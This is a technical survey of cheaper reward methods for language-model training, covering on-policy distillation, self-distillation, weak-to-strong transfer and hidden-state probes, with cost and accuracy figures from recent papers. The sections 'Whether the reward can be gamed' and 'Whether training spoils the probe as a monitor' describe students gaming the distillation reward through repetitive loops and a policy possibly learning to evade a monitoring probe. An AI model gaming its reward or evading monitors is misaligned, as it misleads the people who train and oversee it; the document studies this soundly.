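If the only options are 9 and 8, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the rewards are −1.79 for 9 and +0.81 for 8. The average reward is 0.6 × (−1.79) + 0.4 × 0.81 = −0.75, and the reverse KL is the negative of that, 0.75. "Reverse" means that the average is weighted by the student's probabilities. Forward KL uses the teacher's probabilities instead, as does ordinary training to imitate teacher-written answers.

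In imitation, the student trains only on text that the teacher would write. If the student later makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a situation it never saw in training. On-policy distillation gives the student feedback in those situations.

The usual version ignores how a token affects later rewards. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that this biases the update but makes it much less noisy. Their upper limit on the variance grows with the square of the answer's length, compared with the fourth power when each token also gets credit for later rewards. The usual version can also train on unfinished rollouts and doesn't need a group of answers with different scores.

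### What the savings count

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) contains the best-known comparison of compute use. Qwen's developers continued training a model with 8 billion weights, which had already learned to imitate a stronger model's answers, in two ways. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
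| None | 55.0% | 42.8% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $36,000 for reinforcement learning and $3,600 for distillation. But the $3,600 doesn't include the cost of training the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab, which sells the training service it used, repeated the distillation with a simpler set-up. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on answers to 400,000 prompts brought its AIME 2024 score to 60%, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The company estimated that further fine-tuning would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and that distillation took 9 to 30 times less compute.

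The estimated savings depend on whether the computation for the teacher's answers is counted. In units of 10²⁰ calculations, distillation used 0.82 for the student and 0.84 for the teacher. The extra fine-tuning would take 15 for the student, or 9 times the distillation total. If the teacher also has to write the answers, that adds 34, and the ratio rises to about 30. These figures appear to leave out training on the first 400,000 prompts, which took another 3.8 for the student and 8.5 for the teacher. Including it on both sides reduces the savings to about 3.4 times without the teacher's answers and 4.4 times with them. The fine-tuning figures are also extrapolated, because nobody ran the training on 2 million prompts.

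The company calculated the teacher's compute as if the teacher had 32 billion weights, but it used Qwen3-8B, which performed slightly better as a teacher. Qwen's developers had made Qwen3-8B from the same base model as the student, so the experiment trained the student to be more like a finished model that anyone could already download. This is a fair test of the method, but a team that wanted such a model would not need to repeat it.

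In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained the base model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy received a reward for every token, which helped it match the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computing power. Training the teacher still took 70 steps, so the method saves nothing on the first model. It saves computing power when a suitable teacher already exists or when one teacher trains several students.

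The company also tried distillation with a single prompt, a calculus problem about a limit. The student wrote 5,120 answers to it over 20 steps, compared with 1.9 million in the longest sail-problem run. It then roughly matched the teacher on AIME 2024. One prompt was enough to transfer skill that the teacher had already learned from a whole dataset.

### Restoring a company assistant

Thinking Machines Lab also tested distillation on a more typical business problem, training an assistant to know the company's internal documents and still follow instructions well. It started from Qwen3-8B, measured knowledge with questions about the documents, and measured instruction-following with IF-eval, a test in which a program can check whether the model followed the instructions.

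Fine-tuning on the documents alone taught the model a lot about the company but badly damaged its instruction-following. The company then had the original Qwen3-8B answer prompts from the Tülu 3 collection and mixed these general chats into the training data. Mixtures with at least 30% chat preserved most of the model's instruction-following, but no mixture preserved all of it. LoRA didn't solve the problem either, because the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its earlier behaviour.

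Finally, the company used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The fine-tuned model answered Tülu 3 prompts, and the original model's probabilities supplied the rewards. This stage used no company documents.

| Model | Company knowledge | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
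| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored most of the model's lost ability to follow instructions, and the knowledge score also rose. The company suggests that better chat skills helped the model use its existing knowledge. The assistant still answered fewer than half of the company questions correctly, so an insurer might get better results by putting the relevant documents in the prompt.

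This use of distillation avoids the largest hidden cost, obtaining a teacher, because the teacher is the model that the organisation started from. That model also has exactly the behaviour that the organisation wants back. The results cover one model and one set of documents, and they don't include a restored version of the most damaged model.

Fine-tuning on documents can also damage a model in ways that an average score does not show. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained separate models on individual documents and found 29 that gave the same answer to more than 30% of their questions. Of these, 25 were Llama models that had been trained on research papers and kept answering "yes" or "no". The failures occurred with several training methods, so the model and dataset probably mattered more than the method.

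### Copying the teacher instead of the goal

The reward measures agreement with the teacher, not success at the task. If the teacher never cites the relevant clause when it summarizes an insurance claim, the student model won't learn to cite it.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, using JustRL-1.5B as the student. JustRL-1.5B was made by applying reinforcement learning to a small DeepSeek reasoning model. With that original DeepSeek model as the teacher, the student lost almost everything that reinforcement learning had added. It fell to the same level with a larger teacher from the same DeepSeek series, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student had before distillation. A better benchmark score therefore doesn't make a model a better teacher.

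Copying a teacher's behaviour is useful when that behaviour is the goal. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* describes a test of free training software on a single machine with eight GPUs. The teacher was a Qwen model that had been trained to solve maths problems with shorter answers, and the student was the same model before that training. With no reward for correct answers, the student's average answer length fell from about 18,700 tokens to mostly 5,500–6,700, and its score on held-out problems rose from 0.846 to 0.895. An insurer that already has a model with the right tone, format or answer length could reasonably use it to train another model to match.

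Distillation may not teach the student to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* argues that distillation does broaden what the student can do. Its evidence is that the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, an increase of one problem on each test.

In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked more carefully. They gave two distilled students 256 attempts at every problem from three years of AIME. When only a distilled student had solved a problem, they gave the original student up to 1,024 attempts and checked the solutions by hand. They found no problem that only a distilled student could solve. Distilled students did succeed much more often on problems that the original student could sometimes solve, which is what matters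 for most applications.

### Whether the reward can be gamed

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always means the teacher gives the student's behaviour a high probability. This is true of each token given the text before it. But the student also writes that text, and some text makes almost any continuation easy to predict. For example, after a sentence has appeared ten times in a row, most language models assign a high probability to it appearing again.

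*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of rollouts with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during distillation. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Placing 16 repetitions before the same text reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. When the teacher was allowed to continue from such a loop, it kept repeating it 93% of the time.

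The average reward is never positive, so training mostly lowers the probability of what the student writes. Loops persist because the tokens inside them have rewards close to 0, and training barely lowers their probability.

In one run that Cui and colleagues examined, 99.4% of the student's answers ended up hitting the length limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's answers hit the limit only 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive. The standard warning signs were absent, since the training loss fell smoothly and accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%.

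The problem was visible before training began. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by their average reward from the teacher. The highest-ranked answers were unusually long and repetitive, and hardly any were correct. With a teacher that worked well, the highest-ranked answers were shorter and more often correct. A team can run the same check on a few hundred answers before paying for a training run.

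Excluding from the update any answers that hit the length limit raised average accuracy on four maths tests from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student already trained to imitate the teacher's answers raised it to 16.4% and prevented the loops.

Yu and colleagues changed the reward itself. An ordinary log-ratio has no lower limit, so a few extreme tokens can dominate training. In their run, the most negative 1% of tokens accounted for nearly half of the total update. They replaced each large negative reward a with

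limited reward = 2 × (e^(a/2) − 1)

A reward of −1.8 becomes about −1.2, a reward of −8.7 becomes −1.97, and no reward can fall below −2. The researchers also directly raised the probability of the teacher's likeliest tokens, because the student would rarely write those tokens by chance and so could not earn a reward for them. Together, the changes raised average accuracy from 6.9% to 20.2% and shortened the average answer from 22,395 tokens to 7,294.

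Reverse KL is therefore harder to exploit than a reward model that overrates long or confident answers, but it is not safe to optimise without reading the results.

### Choosing a teacher

Li and colleagues found that training succeeds only if the teacher reasons in a similar way to the student and has learned something the student has not. With JustRL-1.5B as its teacher, a small DeepSeek model closed more than 80% of the gap between them, which came from JustRL-1.5B's further reinforcement learning. The same student gained nothing from a larger DeepSeek model, which scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B but came from the same training process as the student. Both teachers gave higher average rewards to correct answers than to wrong ones, so that comparison alone would not have shown which teacher would fail.

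If the teacher reasons differently from the student, the student can first imitate some of the teacher's answers. Li and colleagues used 200,000 answers for this, which is a substantial amount of extra work that is easy to overlook. Using the prompt format from the teacher's training also helped, and requires no extra work.

Long answers weaken the reward because the student's text drifts from what the teacher would write. Li and colleagues cut off long student solutions at different points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Training worked best with limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 or more. This is a problem for agents that take many steps, but not for 300-token claims summaries.

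The two models should also split text into tokens the same way. Fu and colleagues found that a teacher could penalise a correct marker for the start of the reasoning because it splits that marker into different tokens. Ignoring such markers raised average accuracy on five maths tests from 36.4% to 40.7%. Comparing the two models over several of the teacher's most likely tokens, instead of only the one the student wrote, gave 41.7% even without this correction.

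These requirements rule out many commercial models. The teacher has to return probabilities for text that another model wrote. Any open-weight model can do this, but many commercial services don't offer it. Several commercial providers also forbid customers from using their models' output to train competing models. A lawyer would need to judge whether an insurer's internal summariser competes with a general chatbot. Some open-weight licences also have conditions.

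### Showing the teacher the answer

An organisation without a suitable teacher can use a second copy of the student as the teacher and give it extra information. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). The student sees only the problem. The teacher copy also sees a worked solution, followed by an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The teacher copy never writes its own solution, but reading the worked solution changes the probabilities it gives to the student's tokens. Cursor uses the same idea when it puts a hint in the prompt of a copy.

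The teacher copy stays fixed while the student changes. Zhao and colleagues compare the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary using forward KL, which worked better here than reverse KL. They also limit how much any one token can contribute, because stylistic words would otherwise outweigh the mathematics.

The table shows average accuracy on three competition maths tests, using the best results from each reinforcement learning and OPSD run.

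| Model | No further training | Imitating the solutions | GRPO | OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% |

OPSD clearly beat GRPO only on the smallest model, but it needed far less generated text. For each problem, the student wrote one answer of at most 1,024 tokens, while GRPO used eight answers of up to about 16,000 tokens each, or up to about 128 times as much text. Imitating the same solutions made all three models worse, apparently because the solutions were concise and taught the models to reason too briefly.

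The method still needs worked solutions from a stronger source, in this case a more powerful model. An insurer could use its adjusters' calculations instead, and the method may make better use of them than direct imitation would. However, Zhao and colleagues tested only mathematics, and the student must already be capable enough to use a solution it is shown.

### Transferring what a small model learned

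*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao et al., 2026) uses a small model to improve a larger one. Ordinary distillation does this badly. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters fell from 56.7% to about 50% on AIME 2024 when it learned from JustRL-1.5B, which scored 51.3%.

Their method, Direct-OPD, rewards the change that reinforcement learning made in the small model:

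reward for a token = log(small model's probability after training / its probability before)

If training raised the small model's probability for a token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log 2.5, or about 0.92. Subtracting the earlier model's log probability removes most of the effect of the small model's general weaknesses, which were present both before and after training. A KL penalty keeps the student close to its own starting point.

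This log-ratio can substitute for the original reward, as can the implicit step scores from comparing two copies of a model. The match is exact only if the small model's training reached the best possible policy under a KL penalty. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), a follow-up, does not assume that training reaches that policy in practice.

| Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
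|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek model, 7 billion weights | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

For Qwen3-1.7B, the transfer took about 4 hours on eight GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours, excluding the reinforcement learning that produced JustRL-1.5B. To compare compute, Feng and colleagues trained another small model, which took 160 hours on 32 GPUs, or 5,120 GPU-hours. The same number of steps on the 7-billion-weight model took 10,240 GPU-hours. Direct-OPD therefore needs about half the GPU-hours if an organisation has to do both stages. It saves much more if the organisation can reuse the small model's training, for instance each time it moves to a newer large model.

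The benefit of the transfer depends on how the two models differ. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) transferred several kinds of difference into Qwen3-8B and measured average accuracy on eight maths tests. The change that reinforcement learning made in a 4-billion-weight model gave 45.3%, and the change from fine-tuning gave 36.6%. The difference between a 14-billion-weight model and a 4-billion-weight one gave 18.4%.

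Direct-OPD also needs careful tuning. Feng and colleagues got better results from 2,000-token rollouts than from 6,000-token ones, and the best strength for the KL penalty varied between pairs of models. A higher average reward sometimes came with lower accuracy, so a team needs some problems with checkable answers to decide when to stop training.

### Where to spend scarce labels

A team that must deploy a small model can use its examples with checkable answers to train either that model or a larger teacher. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using them to train the teacher. A larger model succeeds more often, so it learns more from right-or-wrong rewards, and it can then give the student a reward for every token.

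In their method, the teacher first trains with GRPO on the labelled problems, then the student imitates the teacher's answers, and finally on-policy distillation corrects the student's own answers. The table compares this method with two alternatives.

| Training method | Maths, Qwen, 1.7 billion weights | Maths, Llama, 8 billion weights | Code, Qwen, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% | 59.8% | 87.9% |
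| Distillation from a teacher without GRPO | 71.5% | 55.4% | 87.5% |
| GRPO on the teacher, then distillation | 79.3% | 62.1% | 91.2% |

Without reinforcement learning on the task, even a 70-billion-weight Llama teacher produced a worse student than direct training did. Removing either distillation stage lowered the student's score on the first maths test, to 77.6% without the imitation stage and 76.0% without the on-policy stage. A teacher with 14 billion weights did no better than one with 8 billion, so the smallest teacher that learns the task well may be enough.

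Reinforcement learning on the student became more useful after distillation. Sang and colleagues used half the labelled problems for the teacher and saved the other half for the student. Reinforcement learning after distillation then raised the student from 75.4% to 78.5%, slightly below the 79.3% from using all the labels on the teacher.

The comparison keeps the number of labels equal but not the computing power, and reinforcement learning takes more computing power on a larger model. Sang and colleagues also used a large public set of maths problems, so their results don't show whether the rule holds with a few hundred labels. Direct-OPD reverses the order, training a small model first and using it to improve a larger one, to save computing power instead of labels.

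An insurer may not need the small model at all. After GRPO, Qwen3-8B scored 88.4% on the same maths test, 9 percentage points more than the best student model distilled from it. Distilling Qwen3-8B makes sense only if it would be too slow or too expensive to run.

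## Rewards read from a model's internal activations

A teacher model has to process every answer, and it has to be good enough to imitate. A probe can use much less compute because it scores the answer from hidden states, which the policy has already computed if it wrote the answer.

### Why a probe may need few labels

Fine-tuning a reward model can change billions of weights. With a few hundred labels, many different settings of those weights fit equally well, and some of them depend on accidents of the labelled set, such as the length of the answers. The simplest probe just multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

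probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(weighted sum + constant)))

A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters, one weight for each number plus a bias. The probe works only if the model already represents the property in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. The labels are then needed only to find the weights and bias.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) detects unsupported statements by giving a finished answer to a second model and probing that model's hidden states. It uses a linear probe because a probe with several layers could learn to compute the property itself, so its success wouldn't show that the hidden states contained that property. It also compresses the hidden states to their k main directions of variation, so the probe has k + 1 parameters to learn instead of 2,049 to 5,121.

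*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's hidden states can be used to tell if its solution is correct. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempted 3,000 competition maths problems. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each solution, compressed the average to 50 numbers and trained a linear classifier to separate right solutions from wrong ones. The classifier was about 80% accurate at every layer. Labelling every solution wrong would be about 53% accurate, since the Llama model solves about 47% of such problems.

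### A linear scorer for every token

Guo and colleagues then built a reward model called SWIFT. For each token, SWIFT computes two weighted sums of the hidden states from all layers. One is the token's score, and the other becomes a gate between 0 and 1 that determines how much the score counts. The reward for the whole answer is a weighted average:

reward = sum of (gate × score) / sum of gates

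| Token | Gate | Score | Gate × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.5 | | 0.9 |

The reward is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6, which corresponds to a 65% chance that the answer is right. A plain average of the scores would be −0.2, because the second token would count as much as the others. Removing the gates lowered average accuracy on MATH from 57.5% to 54.8%.

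The Llama model has 32 layers and an input layer, each with 4,096 numbers per token. Two weights for each number and two constants make about 270,000 parameters, while the reward models in the comparison have 7 billion or more.

For each dataset, SWIFT learned from 6,000 questions with eight answers each. A program marked the 48,000 answers right or wrong. The table shows best-of-N accuracy averaged over three language models and over N = 4, 16 and 64.

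| Test | One answer, no selection | Best public reward model | Reward model fine-tuned on the same data | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 52.9% | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K | 71.0% | 85.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| AQuA-RAT, algebra word problems | 50.7% | 70.2% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 61.5% | 73.8% | 77.8% | 80.8% |

SWIFT trained on questions from each test's own dataset and on answers from the model it would later score. The public reward models did not have that advantage, although four of the six had trained on MATH and GSM8K questions. The fine-tuned reward model is therefore a fairer comparison. SWIFT beat it on all four tests, by 6.4 points on MATH but only 0.6 on GSM8K. The fine-tuning used a very small LoRA adapter, so more thorough fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap.

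SWIFT's accuracy rose with the number of training questions and had not levelled off at 6,000. The results show that a tiny scorer can work well, but they don't show that a few hundred labels are enough to train it. A small team could still use fewer parameters. When Guo and colleagues used only four layers, they removed 88% of the parameters, and average accuracy on the three maths tests fell from 74.6% to 74.5%.

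They used SWIFT only for best-of-N, which puts less pressure on a scorer than reinforcement learning, and did not train a policy with it.

### Adjusting a judge with a dozen examples

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) needs far fewer labels. It changes a judge's internal activations instead of training a probe to read them. The judge first processes 12 to 130 labelled examples, each with a question such as whether the response meets a given criterion. Attention heads are the components that gather information from earlier tokens, and the method averages each head's output over these examples. To score a new answer, it inserts the averages at selected heads and takes the probability that the judge answers "Yes" as the score.

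The method doesn't change the judge's weights, but it involves a form of training, because a 600-step search uses labelled examples to select the heads. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model as the judge.

| Method | Labelled examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0 | 72.0% |
| Examples in the prompt | 8 | 74.6% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 130 | 73.6% |
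| Inserted activations | 12 | 76.1% |
| Inserted activations | 130 | 77.2% |

Most of the gain came from the first dozen examples. The paper suggests that the method works best on narrow, well-defined tasks, but its results only partly support this. On a benchmark with images, accuracy on safety questions rose from 79.6% to 98.2%, while accuracy on most other subjects changed much less. On text, accuracy rose by 2 points on safety and by 8 on reasoning, a much broader category.

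The method can also correct a known bias toward longer answers. Given a correct answer and a longer wrong one, the ordinary judge chose the correct answer only 1.4% of the time, while the method, using activations from 80 examples, chose it 78.4% of the time. However, the wrong answer was always the lengthened one, so a judge that merely preferred short answers would also do well on this test. The experiments did not include training a policy.

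### Training a model to correct its own claims

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, February 2026) reported a full reinforcement learning run with probes as the reward. The researchers, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct false claims in its own long answers. Gemma-3-12B-IT is an open model from Google with 12 billion weights. Checking such claims takes web searches, which are too expensive for millions of rollouts.

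The team began with about 20,000 prompts on subjects such as biography, medicine and law, and Gemma wrote four answers to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, extracted the checkable claims and looked them up on the web. Of the 65 claims in an average answer, 42 had support, 15 did not, and 8 could not be settled. Gemma then wrote follow-ups to the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions in them. The team trained four probes on these labels.

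| Probe | What it predicts | Training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Which tokens belong to the same claim | Claims marked in more than 70,000 answers |
| Classification | Whether a claim is a hallucination | About 4.7 million claims |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error | 489,260 corrections |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right claim | 138,498 retractions |

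These probes are more complex than a weighted sum. Three use attention to combine information across tokens, and the localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer.

Each round of reinforcement learning had five parts:

1. The policy answered a prompt.
2. The first two probes flagged claims that had at least a 70% chance of being hallucinations.
3. For each flagged claim, the policy wrote 32 follow-ups. In each one it could keep the claim, retract it or replace it with a correction.
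4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma read each follow-up, and the correction or retraction probe computed a score from the frozen copy's hidden states.
5. The optimiser made follow-ups with above-average rewards more probable.

In one example, the policy wrote that the European Commission had blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005. The Commission actually blocked it in 2019. In its follow-up, the policy wrote that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and advised the reader to check. Gemini counted this as a correct retraction.

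The reward also included rubric-like checks, in which the frozen Gemma judged whether each follow-up was readable and specific. Follow-ups that failed earned 0 or −0.2. Good retractions are easier to write than good corrections, so a retraction could earn at most about 0.62, compared with 0.95 for a correction. An adjustable penalty on retractions kept the split close to 60% corrections and 40% retractions. Training took 360 steps with a version of the ScaleRL recipe.

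### What the 58% fall measures

The paper's main result is a 58% fall in hallucinations on 999 new prompts. Its appendix gives enough detail to track hallucinations per answer through each stage, averaged over three runs.

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy, with follow-ups inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
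| After subtracting errors that the follow-ups resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

An organisation that deployed the trained model without the probes would get only the first 10 points. Those points were a side effect, because the reward scored only the follow-ups, not the original answers. The policy's answers still contained about 63 claims, so the improvement did not come from saying less.

Inserting follow-ups into the text contributed the most. An early correction can prevent later claims that build on the mistake, and it seems to make the model more careful in general. This has little to do with reinforcement learning, since the untrained model already gained 24.9 points this way, according to Goodfire's summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*.

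The four systems below all use the probes to flag claims and insert follow-ups.

| System | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Original model | About 31% |
| Model fine-tuned on labelled follow-ups | 39% |
| Model trained with probe rewards | About 57% |
| The same model, choosing the best of 32 follow-ups | 58% |

The reward therefore added about 26 points to a set-up that already achieved 31 without training. Fine-tuning on the same labels, apparently the 176,000 or so successful follow-ups, added only 8 points, although the team evaluated it on a single run.

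After training on the probe scores, the policy resolved 52% of hallucinations with a single follow-up, up from 17% before training. The probe scores were also better than Gemma's written ratings for choosing among follow-ups. When the original model wrote 256 follow-ups to each hallucination, the one with the best probe score resolved the error 34% of the time, compared with 22% for the one that Gemma itself rated highest on a scale of 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's written ratings hallucinated more than it had before training.

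Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model might represent an error internally and still write it. The model may be uncertain whether the task calls for facts or invention, earlier training may have rewarded confident answers, or the part of the network that checks facts may have little influence on the output.

### What the policy still gets wrong

The classification probe caught 56% of the hallucinations in the final answers. The policy corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. The follow-ups therefore resolved about a third of the hallucinations in the final answers (0.56 × 0.58 = 0.32). More than half of these were retractions, which prevent a false belief but do not give the reader the right answer.

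After training, the policy almost never kept a true claim that the probe had wrongly flagged, whereas the original model kept such claims 29% to 43% of the time, depending on the run. Keeping a claim always earned a reward of 0, so the policy had no reason to learn when to do it. As a result, the follow-ups spoiled about 0.9 correct claims per answer while resolving 3.1 errors. The 58% figure already includes the effect of the spoiled claims.

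In about 3% of answers, a mistaken follow-up disrupted the rest of the text. For example, while answering a question about a real American court case, the policy wrote that it had never heard of the case. It then kept discussing the case and repeatedly retracted what it said, which would be unacceptable in an insurer's letter to a customer.

Another weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for the probes and then graded the trained policy, with the same instructions and tools. If Gemini consistently mislabels a certain kind of claim, the probes will have learned the mistake and the evaluation won't reveal it. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels by hand, but the headline figures still depend on Gemini's grading.

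### What the probes cost

In the first 300 steps, the policy wrote about 9.8 million follow-ups that needed a reward. Gemini's web searches cost $35 per thousand, so using Gemini as the judge would have cost at least $344,064. Scoring with the probes and the frozen Gemma took 12.43 hours on 128 H200 GPUs, or about 1,590 GPU-hours. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, that is $3,818, which is 90 times cheaper.

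These figures exclude the cost of the labels. Gemini graded about 659,000 follow-ups for the two reward probes. At one search each, that would cost about $23,000 and reduce the saving on a single run from 90 times to about 13. Checking 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, would take roughly another million searches, or $35,000. A run with Gemini as the judge would also need those labels, because it would still use probes to find the claims. An organisation could spread the labelling cost by reusing the probes in later runs.

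Goodfire's summary says the training run cost about $2,500, which is less than the paper's figure for rewards alone. The difference is small compared with the cost of either the labelling or a judge. *Features as Rewards* is good evidence that probes can make scoring cheap, but it does not show that they need few labels.

### Whether training spoils the probe as a monitor

Training a model against a probe can teach it to evade the probe, which would make the probe useless for monitoring the finished model. Prasad and colleagues reply that their reward probes used the hidden states of a frozen copy of the model, so the policy could raise its reward only by changing its text, not by changing its own hidden states.

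Their measurements support this. The reward probes selected equally good follow-ups whether they used hidden states from the frozen copy or the trained policy. When no follow-ups were inserted, the probes that flag hallucinations caught 62% of them in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained policy's. However, training never rewarded the policy for avoiding detection by these probes, so this was not a hard test of them. A policy can also find text that misleads a frozen probe, as it can with any other reward model. The team accepts that further optimisation might make the probes unreliable.

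### A probe trained on 500 answers

The best evidence for probes with few labels comes from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026), which used a linear probe to check science answers against rubrics. A frozen Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters processes the question, the answer and one criterion. The probe uses the hidden state at the last token to estimate the chance that the answer meets the criterion. The reward combines these estimates with the rubric's weights.

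GPT-4o labelled 500 answers, on several criteria each, for the probe that supplied the reward. The 3,766 labels cost about $2.43. The team then used GRPO to train a policy with 4 billion weights, and GPT-4o's rubric score for the policy rose from 0.232 to 0.643. The policy reached only 0.594 when an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model supplied the reward through written verdicts.

The probe cut judging time from 25 hours to 2.3. It shortened the whole run only from 11 hours to about 9, because the calls ran in parallel and the policy still had to write its answers.

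In a separate test, Xie and colleagues varied the number of training questions. Each question had two answers and about 7.5 criteria, so 50 questions provided about 750 labels. The table shows macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally.

| Training questions | Approximate labels | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 750 | 0.767 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 0.805 |
| 250 | 3,800 | 0.818 |
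| 500 | 7,500 | 0.828 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 0.834 |

Increasing the labeled data from 100 to 1,000 questions raised the probe's score by only 0.029. The same small model scored 0.443 when it had to write its verdict. These results are what we would expect if the hidden states already contained most of the information the probe needed.

An insurer could do the same with its five-criterion rubric for customer replies. Labelling 100 replies would produce 500 labels. At 30 seconds per label, a claims expert would need about four hours, which would cost $250 at $60 an hour. The insurer would still need good rubrics, which the science dataset already had.

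A probe also becomes less accurate on unfamiliar text. On answers from two other model families, agreement fell from 0.835 to 0.741. A probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine. A policy's answers change during training, so an insurer should expect some of this decline and label a few of the new answers as they change.

GPT-4o both supplied the labels and graded the final policies, which raises the same concern as Gemini's double role. Two other checks reduce this concern. In a blind comparison, team members preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained policy's on 72 of 100 questions. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark, also rose from 33.5% to 38.8% after training. The experiment covers only one policy and one kind of rubric.

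### Why accuracy is not enough

Xie and colleagues also trained policies with probes on larger and smaller models. The first column of scores comes from probes trained on 1,000 questions, and the second from policies trained with probes that used 500 labelled answers.

| Model the probe reads | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Final score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 0.793 | 0.562 |
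| 1.7 billion weights | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion weights | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion weights | 0.864 | 0.506 |

Training with the most accurate probe produced the worst policy, possibly because the larger probes gave many of the policy's answers scores close to the maximum, which left GRPO little to distinguish them by. Chance may also account for some of the differences between policies.

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) built directly on *Features as Rewards* in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, and reached a similar conclusion with a different use of probes. They trained a model to write new training problems for another model, the solver. They counted a maths or coding problem as useful if the solver got it right in one, two or three of eight attempts. Running those attempts for every new problem would be slow, so they used a probe to predict from a frozen model's hidden states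 whether a problem would be useful.

The team trained the probes on 1,757 to 4,680 labelled problems, depending on the task and solver. With probe rewards, the share of useful coding problems rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a solver with 3 billion weights, and from 5.3% to 12.6% for one with 7 billion. The team measured these shares by running the solver rather than using the probe's predictions. For bugs planted in real software, the share rose from 9.8% to 19.6% in a single run.

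Producing the labels took more work than their number suggests. Each coding label required eight attempts, and the team discarded surplus negative examples to balance the set. The probe for the smaller solver used 1,765 useful problems. If about 10% of the original problems were useful, finding that many would have required about 140,000 attempts on about 17,500 problems.

Before training, Wolf and colleagues measured how much each probe's reward varied across problems the untrained model wrote. They chose probes partly on this basis, because an accurate and well-calibrated probe can still give nearly every problem the same score. A small team can run this check without new labels.

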